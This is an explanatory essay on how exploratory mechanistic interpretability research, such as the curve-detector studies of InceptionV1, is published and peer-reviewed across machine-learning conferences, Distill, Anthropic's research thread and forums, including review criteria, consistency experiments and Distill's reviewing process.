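# How exploratory interpretability research is published and reviewed

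## What exploratory interpretability work is and what review is meant to do

In exploratory interpretability research, people look inside trained neural networks and report what they find, usually without having predicted it and often without improving a score on any test. Much of this work first appeared in the web journal Distill, on a site that the AI company Anthropic runs for its own interpretability research, and on internet forums, rather than in the conferences and journals that publish most machine learning research. These outlets check work in very different ways, and some hardly check it before it appears.

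A neural network is a large set of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. In the kind discussed here, each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by a set of numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. This output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are mostly right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers can therefore read every number in a network exactly and still not know how it solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through the computations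 in its weights and activations.

### The curve detectors

InceptionV1 is an image network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It was not trained specifically to detect curves, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported a family of neurons in an early layer that fire for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their essay, *Zoom In*, was written by a team at OpenAI and published in Distill. Each neuron fires for curves at one angle, and together the neurons cover all angles. A feature is a property of the input that a network appears to represent internally, such as a curve at a certain angle.

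According to *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the work began in mid-2018, when Chris Olah noticed that the curve neurons formed a family and started plotting their responses. The team expected to need a week to understand these ten neurons but spent months on them. They chose something as modest as curves because researchers mostly agreed that networks contain edge detectors but disagreed about whether they contain detectors for heads or cars, and curves lie somewhere in between.

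*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the neurons really do detect curves. Four concern what makes them fire:

- If a researcher starts from noise and adjusts an image to make one of the neurons fire as hard as possible, the image turns into curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
- It fires for artificial drawings of curves near that angle, and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
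- If someone rotates a photograph that makes one neuron fire, that neuron gradually goes quiet and the neuron for the next angle takes over.

The remaining arguments come from the wiring. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, and these weights are arranged in the shape of the curve, so the neuron in effect detects the right tangent at each point. Simpler detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights and suppress it. A circuit is a set of connected parts, like this one, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as we would expect if their inputs detect curves. Finally, if the account of the wiring is right, setting the weights by hand should produce a curve detector. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021)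 gives the details of that test, in which the hand-built neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

*Curve Detectors* acknowledges a weakness in its evidence. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly one chosen neuron had fired for each. His labels matched the strong activations well, but those are rare, and most of the images he would have called curves seem to fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not publish the usual plot of how many curves the neuron catches and misses. When they weighted each case by activation size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

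It would be wrong to say that nobody could have predicted any of this. *Zoom In* itself describes curve detectors as something one might guess at beforehand. Neuroscientists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals, and figures in a 2013 paper on image networks hinted at them. The better example of a surprise is another family in the same network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that fire when an image has fine texture on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other, a pattern that the team had not expected to find. Later layers use these neurons mainly to find the boundaries of objects, which makes sense once one thinks of a sharp foreground against an out-of-focus background. The team then found similar neurons in three other image networks. That is a replication, meaning a matching result with a new model, new data or an independent method.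 (A reproduction is the same result again from the same model, data and method.)

Both findings are exploratory because the team had no fixed hypothesis when they started looking. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) draw the usual distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers stated before they saw the data. In exploratory research, people gather information about something they know little about, look for patterns and come away with hypotheses. Much of machine learning research is not purely one or the other. The typical paper is benchmark-driven, meaning it introduces a new method and shows that it scores higher than older ones on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argue that such papers are treated as confirmatory research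 and mostly shouldn't be, because the people who invented the method also chose the comparison, which tends to favour it.

They also treat exploratory and confirmatory as two ends of a scale. The work on curve detectors began as exploration in 2018, when the team noticed a family of neurons. It was close to a confirmatory test by the time the team built a replacement by hand to see whether it would behave like the original.

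### An unpredicted result can still be testable

How a researcher came by a claim has little to do with whether anyone can test it, but critics of exploratory work sometimes move from "nobody predicted it" to "nobody can test it." Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, so an explanation that no evidence could count against does not qualify. *Zoom In* similarly requires that anyone who understands a circuit be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

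Besides its individual findings, *Zoom In* made three general claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality). The authors thought they might be wrong somewhere. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

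Others have since revised parts of this work. The ten curve detectors left gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that splits the original network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Gorton found further curve detectors in several of the gaps. They were spread over combinations of neurons, so they could not have been found by studying single neurons. Gorton describes this as a very early report based on examples. A check like this can easily go wrong. A popular copy of InceptionV1 for another software library differed slightly from the original in one type of layer, which changed its behaviour significantly, and Gorton had to repair the copy first.

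The evidence for universality is more mixed. In 2020 the authors called their own evidence for it anecdotal. Three years later Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same task, addition with a remainder, had learned quite different circuits, which looked like a counterexample. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the circuits only seemed different and share an underlying geometry, provided that the networks' internal encoding of the numbers meets certain conditions. It concludes only that universality might be true after all. Universality is testable, since experiments have produced evidence both against it and for it.

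The claim about features is harder to refute. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction, meaning any weighted combination of neurons in a layer. A single neuron without one clear meaning, such as the one it reports that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, therefore doesn't disprove the claim. *Zoom In* also presents its claims partly as advice on how it is useful to think about networks, and advice can't be false in the way that a prediction can. A sceptic can fairly complain about this, but the complaint applies to the general theory and not to the curve detectors.

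### Benchmark, user study or natural science

Although the findings were testable, the researchers worried about how others would judge them because they considered interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term they took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. People in such a field do not yet agree on what they are studying, which methods to use or how to tell a good result from a poor one.

According to *Zoom In*, interpretability researchers lacked agreed standards and had tried borrowing them from neighbouring fields. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Those from human-computer interaction preferred user experiments, such as testing whether people predict a network's behaviour better after seeing an explanation. Both standards measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues instead wanted to know whether researchers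 were learning true statements, so they proposed the standards of natural science, under which researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism, make empirical claims about it, and let others try to disprove them.

The proposal suited the kind of work its proponents did, which is a reason for some caution, but the work on curve detectors illustrates their concern. The team built a prototype that used these neurons to trace curves in photographs, and wrote that conventional algorithms would probably do better. Months of careful work would therefore likely have counted as a failure on a curve-tracing benchmark. *Zoom In* admits that the natural-science standard has a drawback too. It is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, so researchers have to make claims about tiny parts of one and hope that these will eventually add up to an understanding of the whole.

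Six years later, the field has more measures but still no agreed standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework as a starting point. It covers all three traditions by calling for causal experiments on the network, pointing to several existing benchmarks, and including tests of whether explanations help people. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four common families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict, criteria much like those in *Zoom In*. None of the four meets all three criteria, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers used to find the missing curve detectors, fail on reproducibility.

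### The jobs of review

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper, and an editor or committee uses their reports to accept or reject it. Review does several jobs at once. The first five below come from a list that Distill's editors published when they suspended the journal after about five years (Distill, 2021). The sixth, credit, appears elsewhere in the same essay as a reason for founding the journal.

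- Catching errors, including results that nobody else can reproduce.
- Filtering, so that researchers do not spend time on papers that are not worth it.
- Giving feedback, especially to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask.
- Making research groups answer each other's criticism.
- Fairness, since reviewers who do not know the authors' names may give unknown people a better hearing.
- Credit for careers, because universities and employers count accepted papers.

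The editors doubted that journals do these jobs well. They thought it unclear how many errors review catches, and more recent evidence from interpretability somewhat supports that doubt. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that examines how research was carried out as well as how it was written up. On 30 pieces of interpretability research, some by people and some by AI agents, it raised 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. That figure comes from the tool's makers and does not show how many of the issues would have changed a conclusion.

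*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network. Both papers were careful and reasonably passed peer review, but it took a later, third paper to show that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues add that much criticism of this kind sits in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find it.

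The Distill editors observed that most papers have an audience of a handful of specialists, who are the same people a journal would ask to review them, so filtering saves very little reading. They also found that reviewers put in far more effort when a paper was controversial and their comments would appear as a contribution in their own right. They thought that authors often get better feedback by asking colleagues before release. That is probably true for people who have such colleagues, but it doesn't help the junior researchers on the editors' list.

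The sources disagree most about credit. Distill's founders hoped that a proper journal would make universities take interactive articles and explanations seriously. By 2021 the editors had given up on this idea because open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. Herrmann and colleagues, writing about exploratory work in general, still consider acceptance at a major venue decisive because researchers otherwise have little incentive to do such work. These views are compatible if conservative institutions judge work by the venue's standing, which a small new journal lacked.

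The outlets below differ mainly in whether someone independent can reject a work. In self-publication, the authors or their employer release the work, and any criticism comes as post-publication review, which cannot stop the work from appearing. A research update is a short public note on preliminary results that its authors label as less than a paper. At a non-archival workshop, organisers select papers, but these do not count as formally published and the authors may submit them elsewhere.

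| Outlet | Period | Who decides | What they check before release | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large machine learning conferences | Ongoing in 2026 | Committee, on reviewers' reports | Soundness, novelty, importance | Accepted papers; at some conferences also the reviews |
| Distill | 2017 to July 2021, then on hiatus | Volunteer editors, with outside reviewers | Scientific content and quality of explanation | Articles, their source files and corrections |
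| Transformer Circuits thread (Anthropic) | Since 2021 | The authors and their employer | Whatever the authors and their colleagues choose to check | Articles, some with comments from outside researchers |
| Research updates on the same thread | Since 2023 | The authors and their employer | Less than for a full article | Short notes with a warning that results are preliminary |
| Forums such as LessWrong | Ongoing in 2026 | The author, within the moderators' rules | Nothing, as a rule | Post, comments and votes |
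| Non-archival workshops | Ongoing in 2026 | Organisers, on short reviews | Relevance and basic soundness | Usually the accepted papers |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal | Since 2022 | Editors, on reviewers' reports | Technical correctness ahead of importance | Papers and reviews |

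## How machine-learning conferences review papers, and where exploratory results fit badly

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The three most prestigious general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Critics complain that reviewers there expect either a theorem or a method that beats earlier ones, and mark down papers that only report findings about the inside of a network. The 2026 reviewing instructions mostly contradict those expectations, but there is less evidence about whether reviewers follow the instructions than the critics' confidence would suggest.

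### From submission to decision

In 2026 ICML planned a process of about three months, from a deadline on 28 January to decisions on 30 April:

1. Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, a website that handles submissions and reviews.
2. Reviewers look through the abstracts and "bid" on papers that interest them and that they feel qualified to judge. The organisers use these bids to help assign papers.
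3. Each reviewer has four weeks to write a report and fill in a form with grades.
4. The authors reply. Reviewers may follow up once and authors may answer once more, with a limit of 5,000 characters per round.
5. The reviewers discuss the paper with the area chair, a researcher who oversees its review, where the authors cannot see. They then update their grades and justify their final recommendation.
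6. The chairs decide and notify the authors.

The other two conferences differ mainly in what authors can do after the reviews arrive. NeurIPS bases its decision on the original submission. Authors may describe new results in their reply, but they cannot upload a revised paper or other files, or include links, so they can't provide a new figure if a reviewer doubts one in the paper. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, and it encourages area chairs to meet reviewers online about borderline cases.

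During the 2026 ICLR review round, somebody obtained the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before the discussion, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended (ICLR, 2026). Authors who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer had to hope that the new chair would see this from the comments.

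### What reviewers grade

ICML reviewers give each paper four grades, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Soundness concerns whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. Presentation covers the writing and the comparison with earlier work. Significance covers how important the problem is, how far the paper advances understanding or practice, and whether others are likely to build on it. Originality includes new insights as well as new tasks, methods, theory or data. Reviewers then recommend a decision on a scale from 1 to 6 and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

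ICML and NeurIPS tell reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR reviewers consider what question or problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. ICLR also tells reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it lacks state-of-the-art results, meaning the best score so far on some benchmark.

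NeurIPS also asks authors to choose a contribution type, which they cannot change later. The five types are General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results, and none is specifically for experimental discoveries. NeurIPS (2026) lists the 2019 "lottery ticket" paper, an experimental study of training small parts of a network, as an example of the General type. An exploratory interpretability paper would presumably belong there too.

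Concept & Feasibility may be a poor fit for an essay like *Zoom In*, which makes three broad and admittedly speculative claims. The category has a higher bar for significance and originality, and NeurIPS expects strong support even for ideas too big to validate in a single paper, in contrast to workshops, where it says ideas may have only partial support.

### The form applied to *Curve Detectors*

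*Curve Detectors*, the 2020 article on ten neurons in InceptionV1, appeared in Distill, so any conference grades for it are hypothetical. On the 2026 ICML form they might look like this:

| Item | How the article would fare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Ten neurons in an early layer each detect curves at one angle | Easy to write, no grade |
| Soundness | Several kinds of evidence agree, but one person labelled the images | Passes, probably "good" |
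| Presentation | Clear argument that relies on many images | Passes as a web article, unclear as a PDF |
| Significance for understanding | Thorough account of a very small part of one network | No clear answer |
| Significance for practice | Conventional algorithms would probably trace curves better | Fails |
| Originality | New insight into an existing network | Passes |
| Key questions for the authors | Do other networks have these neurons? Would a second person label the images the same way? | No grade |
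| Limitations | The authors discuss the weakness in their labelling | Passes |
| Ethical concerns | None evident | Passes |
| Overall recommendation | Between 3 (weak reject) and 5 (accept) | No clear answer |
| Confidence | Low for a reviewer who has never studied single neurons | Depends on the reviewer |

A reviewer checking soundness would see several kinds of evidence for the same conclusion. The reviewer could fairly criticize the hand labelling, but this weakens only one of the arguments. The team's openness about it should also help, since ICML tells reviewers to reward authors who are frank about limitations.

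Significance is much harder to grade. The article advances our understanding of ten neurons, and nobody knew in 2020 whether small findings like this would together amount to something important. A reviewer judging whether others would build on the work could not have known that Gorton would study the same neurons four years later. The article does badly on practical use, but ICML treats that as only one way for a paper to be significant, so the article could still qualify.

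On ICML's overall scale, a 5 is for papers with good or excellent evaluation and either high impact on at least one area of AI or moderate-to-high impact on several. A 4, or weak accept, is for a technically solid paper that others are likely to build on but that has weaknesses such as limited evaluation. *Curve Detectors* fits this description rather well. But ICML asks reviewers to use both 4 and 3 sparingly, so a reviewer who would naturally give it a 4 is under some pressure to move up to a 5, for an impact that nobody can yet demonstrate, or down to a 2, for which "weak evaluation" is a listed reason. The written criteria don't rule the article out, but its acceptance would depend heavily on how generously reviewers interpret "impact" and "evaluation".

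### Novelty read as a new method

The complaint about novelty is old. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, observed that nearly every call for papers used the word and that organisers rarely defined it. Woods thought that people usually took it to mean a new algorithm or model, which discouraged researchers who had learned something from running existing algorithms on new data. Vague rules were partly to blame then. The current wording at ICML and NeurIPS gives reviewers much less excuse, so if the problem persists, habit is now the main cause.

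*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides the most systematic evidence about the field's values. It covers the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%.

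Pairs of annotators independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about individual values. After correcting for chance, their agreement on which values each paper contained was only moderate (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed better on how common the values were relative to each other. A figure like 96% is unlikely to be badly wrong, but small differences in how common the values are don't mean much.

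Birhane and colleagues argue that authors write to win over reviewers, so these papers reveal what authors believe reviewers want. This is plausible, but it makes the papers evidence about authors' beliefs rather than reviewers' decisions. The sample contains only accepted papers that later became famous, so we cannot tell whether leaving out performance lowers a paper's chances of acceptance. A paper might also mention performance in passing and be accepted for something else. The sample ends in 2019, well before the current instructions.

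### Requests for baselines and larger models

Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, claim that reviewers of purely experimental papers often ask for better performance in applications or for theoretical justification. They did not count reviews, and they describe their evidence as "folklore". It consists of reports that reviewers behave this way, the many workshops for experimental work, and gaps in the conferences' subject areas, calls for papers and guidelines.

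Herrmann and colleagues agree completely with this account and quote it at length. They add that research meant to improve understanding gets less encouragement than research meant to improve a score, which they attribute partly to the field's origins. Researchers trained in mathematics are used to proofs and those trained in engineering are used to working systems, so both groups are slow to recognise the value of an experiment that provides neither. The explanation is reasonable, but their evidence that reviewers neglect such work comes largely from Nakkiran and Belkin, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of that neglect.

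The written rules are again more moderate than the habit that critics describe. ICLR allows reviewers to request additional experiments if these are limited in scope and test results already in the paper. Its two sample reviews are less helpful. Both concern new algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the negative one, the reviewer asks many questions about tuning, numbers of runs and comparisons with an older algorithm. These are good questions about an algorithm, but they don't show reviewers how to judge a claim that a neuron detects curves.

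Some requests for more models are fair. A reviewer should ask about other networks when a paper claims that image networks in general form curve detectors, but a claim that they exist in InceptionV1 needs evidence only from InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* did check three other networks. Nakkiran and Belkin propose a sensible rule that reviewers who want more experiments should name the unsupported claim and the experiment that would support it. Without such a rule, a reviewer can easily write "try a larger model" without considering that this may take a lot of work. The curve detector team spent months on ten neurons, while ICML allows two weeks for the whole discussion with authors.

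Reviewers' habits are probably the main problem, but the ICML scale reinforces them. It counts limited evaluation as a weakness without defining evaluation for a paper that has no method to evaluate.

### A hypothesis stated in advance

None of the three conferences requires authors to settle on a hypothesis before they look at the data, but some of the guidance assumes that they have one. ICML suggests that reviewers check "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments". ICLR's first key question is what specific question or problem the paper tackles. Its examples of a paper's objective are addressing a known problem better, drawing attention to a new one, and introducing or explaining a theoretical finding. They don't include reporting an unexpected experimental finding, although ICLR elsewhere counts new empirical knowledge as a contribution.

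This is often a small obstacle for a finished piece of exploratory work. *Curve Detectors*, for example, could ask whether certain neurons detect curves and organise its evidence around that question. The obstacle is larger for a catalogue of everything researchers found in one layer, because its value lies in the range of findings and each is checked only lightly.

Authors can also get around the problem by writing the paper as if they had predicted the result all along. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and Herrmann and colleagues list it among the practices that make machine learning results unreliable. Readers of such a paper would wrongly think that the hypothesis had survived a test. The rules are partly the cause, since a box for "exploratory" on the form would remove much of the temptation.

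### Nine pages in a PDF

The written rules are clearly why exploratory results fit the format badly. NeurIPS accepts papers only as PDFs and limits the main text, including figures and tables, to nine pages. References and appendices don't count towards the limit, and authors may upload a separate archive of up to 100 megabytes with code or data, but reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material.

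The nine-page limit matters more for *Curve Detectors*, whose evidence is largely visual, than for a paper whose main result is a table of scores. Nine pages can hold a selection of the images, but a sceptical reader would need the full set to check whether the authors picked the ones that suited them. The rules allow authors to link to the full set on a website that reviewers can visit anonymously, but a busy reviewer can ignore the link.

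There is a decent argument for the nine-page limit. Reviewers have several papers to read in a few weeks, and without a limit authors would have little reason to decide what is important. A more modest change would keep the limit and require reviewers to look at the images behind the main claim.

### Reviewers from other specialisms

Bidding works well if enough suitable reviewers see a paper and want to review it. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, including optimisation, robotics, theory, and AI for creatives, but neither interpretability nor experimental science. NeurIPS states that the list is incomplete and encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods. But anyone submitting a paper on curve detectors would have to choose a topic such as computer vision or deep learning, and a vision researcher may reasonably expect a vision paper to improve computer vision. Nakkiran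 and Belkin complained in 2022 that, without a subject area of their own, experimental papers scatter among groups of reviewers who apply different standards.

The conferences have safeguards against unqualified reviewing. NeurIPS tells reviewers to contact the area chair if they feel unqualified for a paper. ICML asks reviewers to rate their confidence, where a 2 means they quite likely missed central parts of the paper and a 1 means their review is an educated guess. An area chair can give a low-confidence review less weight, although ICML publishes no formula for doing so.

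The rules list topics too coarsely, but matching reviewers to papers more closely would solve only part of the problem. Until the field agrees on standards, two careful, well-qualified reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about *Curve Detectors*.

### The proposal for a separate subject area

Nakkiran and Belkin wanted conferences to create a subject area called "Experimental Science of Machine Learning", with its own best-paper award. Papers in it would aim to understand learning systems rather than improve them. It would exclude papers that are mainly theoretical or motivated by an application, since conferences already have a place for both.

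Nakkiran and Belkin describe several types of paper that would qualify. One type reports a surprising experiment and doesn't have to explain the result. Others propose a general conjecture from many experiments, extend or refute an earlier finding, or make a vague common belief testable. The last type introduces a new measuring instrument, and their example is feature visualisation, the image-optimising technique that the curve team used. *Curve Detectors* would fit somewhere between this last type and the papers that extend an earlier finding.

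Nakkiran and Belkin count an experiment as surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than to 99%, would have predicted the wrong result. They say reviewers should not reject a paper just because its result didn't surprise them, since a single reviewer can't know what all the experts think. They think publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm, while suppressing a surprising one does serious harm. This standard seems too relaxed for a conference that receives many thousands of papers, because unsurprising experiments use up reviewers' time and readers' attention. It would work better alongside a firm check of the evidence.

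Four years later, NeurIPS has adopted part of the idea by giving reviewers different guidance for different types of contribution. A theory paper no longer needs experiments, but experimental science has no equivalent protection. The nearest type is Negative Results, which NeurIPS restricts to findings that contradict a popular view and include deeper analysis. High-low frequency detectors would not qualify because, although they were surprising, they didn't contradict anything researchers generally believed.

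### How much depends on chance

An exploratory paper may be rejected because of prejudice or bad luck. NeurIPS has twice measured how much luck affects decisions. In 2014 the organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a variant of the test to see whether decisions had become less consistent (*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, 2021).

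In 2021, two sets of committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and one recommended 206 while the other recommended 195, according to NeurIPS. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that they disagreed on 23% of the papers, or about 203. Both sets rejected most of the papers, and they agreed on accepting only about 99. Each therefore rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted, much as in 2014. Review is clearly better than chance, though by less than authors might hope, since accepting the same numbers of papers at random would have led to disagreement on about 35%.

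The duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest, 22.7% compared with 25.8%. NeurIPS suggests that authors in the experiment may have behaved differently, which could have skewed the results somewhat.

*A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021) examines where the disagreement comes from by treating each 2014 score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers recognise in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores (1.28 out of 2.55) reflects shared judgement and the other half individual opinion. The correlation between the two committees' scores was also roughly 0.5.

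Among papers submitted in 2014, reviewers' scores correlated with citation counts seven years later for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. Reviewers were apparently much better at recognising poor papers than at predicting which of the decent ones would matter. This is a particular problem for exploratory work, because the case for it often depends on what other researchers will later do with it.

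Given these experiments, a conference's rejection of a good interpretability paper is weak evidence of bias, because conferences reject plenty of good papers of every kind. To establish bias, one would need to show that exploratory papers do worse than other papers of similar quality, and the overall disagreement figures are not broken down by type of paper.

### Accepted papers and papers that nobody submitted

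Machine-learning conferences accept many interpretability papers, including two well-known ones at ICLR in 2023. In the first, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm a small network uses to add two numbers and find the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They were studying "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In the second, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John", a task called indirect object identification.

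Neither paper's main contribution was a higher benchmark score, so the strongest version of the complaint is false. But both papers studied tasks with right answers, which made them easier to review. Nanda and colleagues also defined numerical measures that tracked the network's progress before its answers improved, and Wang and colleagues tested their explanation against three quantitative criteria. *Curve Detectors* is harder to check in these ways, because what counts as a curve in a photograph is partly a matter of judgement. The acceptance of the two ICLR papers is therefore better evidence of how reviewers treat interpretability work that can be presented as a test than of how they treat open-ended exploration. Acceptance is also weak evidence that an explanation is right, since the competing accounts by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues both passed peer review.

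Some influential work, however, has appeared outside these conferences. Nakkiran and Belkin chose the 2017 feature visualisation article as their model for papers that introduce a new scientific instrument, and followed the presentation in *Zoom In*. Both articles appeared in Distill. Anthropic's researchers published much of their best-known work directly on their own site.

Researchers had reasons other than bad reviewing to publish these articles outside conferences. Distill allowed interactive figures of any length. Researchers in companies may also need the credit less. Woods notes that for many people in industry, a conference paper makes relatively little difference to their reputation or success. When an article was never submitted to a conference, we can't tell how reviewers would have judged it. We can conclude at most that authors who had a choice preferred another outlet.

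Little is known about the exploratory work that conferences reject or discourage. ICML and NeurIPS publish the reviews of accepted papers, but they publish those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and authors who agree are unlikely to be typical. Nobody has a record of the papers that researchers reshaped to look like hypothesis tests, or never wrote because they expected rejection. A fair test of how reviewers treat exploratory work would be to write up the same finding twice, once as a discovery and once with a method and a benchmark attached, and send the two versions to different committees. Given how often committees disagree about identical papers, it would take a few hundred such pairs to learn much.

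## How Distill reviewed articles and why it stopped

Distill was a free online journal of machine learning research that formally launched in March 2017 and stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. Outside reviewers assessed its articles and editors could reject them, as at a conference. But Distill published web pages of any length and did not expect authors to offer a new method or a better score. It was therefore a small test of how exploratory work fares under peer review without most of the rules that suit such work badly. The scientific side of the review seems to have worked. The journal stopped mainly because a few volunteers were trying to teach authors, judge their submissions and also publish research of their own in the journal.

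### Credit for explanations

Distill's founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In their launch announcement, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), they complained that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none dedicated to interactive diagrams and explanations. Most venues published PDFs, which can't hold interactive diagrams. People who made such work often got no academic credit unless they also wrote conventional papers about it, which Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* calls "proxy papers".

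The founders wanted such work to count as a publication, so Distill's articles had the usual library identifiers and appeared in Google Scholar. Distill also refused articles that were substantially similar to work published elsewhere, because the editors did not want people to see it as a home for blog posts that accompany the real paper. This policy may have made the journal look more serious, but authors could not also publish the same article at a conference.

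Olah (2017) also had personal reasons. Most articles on his blog had taken him 50 to 200 hours each, and people had read them more than two million times, yet he worried that explaining other people's discoveries was not quite legitimate research. He argued that the field needed such work because it becomes exhausting to follow when people rush out discoveries without explaining them well, a problem he called research debt. He also thought a blog was a poor place for joint work because its owner gets too much of the credit.

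None of this was specifically about interpretability, and the articles available at launch mostly explained known techniques. But Michael Nielsen, a member of Distill's steering committee, hoped people might one day do exploratory research inside an article. In his own announcement, also called *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) imagined readers changing a model in the article and trying out their own hypotheses.

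Researchers who studied individual neurons benefited from the same freedom, since much of their evidence consists of images. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about writing for Distill, Greydanus (2020) observed that it was hard to publish a deep learning paper without a table of record scores. He thought Distill's articles read more like natural science, in which authors collect data, analyse it and report what they found.

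### From submission to notes in the margin

Authors submitted an article to Distill by putting it in a repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and track changes to them, and then emailing the editors. Authors could keep the repository private during review. The editors considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted.

An editor first decided whether the article looked suitable, which took roughly one to four weeks. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers with the expertise it needed, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviews went into GitHub "issues", the discussion threads that programmers normally use to report faults. According to its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, Distill published each accepted article as soon as its review ended. It also made the article's repository and reviews public. If an article wasn't published,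 its authors could keep the reviews private, so the public record has much the same gap as at ICML and NeurIPS.

Review continued after publication. Any reader could open a new issue, and if an author failed to address a significant one, Distill could display it in the margin of the article. This was a stronger penalty than a critical comment at the bottom of the page, because readers would see the objection next to the claim.

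The official timings look too short. Greydanus advised authors to expect writing and review each to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. Based on ICML's timetable, that would mean around six months of review.

Distill did not let editors handle their own articles or any article they could not judge objectively. A temporary "acting editor" from the relevant field, with no close ties to the authors, handled these articles instead. Distill made the acting editor's identity public if the article was published.

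### What reviewers graded

In 2018 Distill asked the public to comment on a draft form for reviewers. The resulting worksheet has three headings and eleven questions that reviewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Heading | What reviewers grade |
|---|---|
| Advancing the Dialogue | Significance of the contributions |
| Outstanding Communication | Structure; writing style; style of the diagrams and interfaces; how much these or other "tools for thought" contribute; readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
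| Scientific Correctness & Integrity | Support for the claims; discussion of limitations; ease of replicating or falsifying the results; citation of relevant work; overall intellectual honesty |

Under the first heading, reviewers also describe in words what the article contributes. This can be new results, conceptual progress, better or different explanations, new interfaces or social impact. None of the eleven grades measures novelty or benchmark performance.

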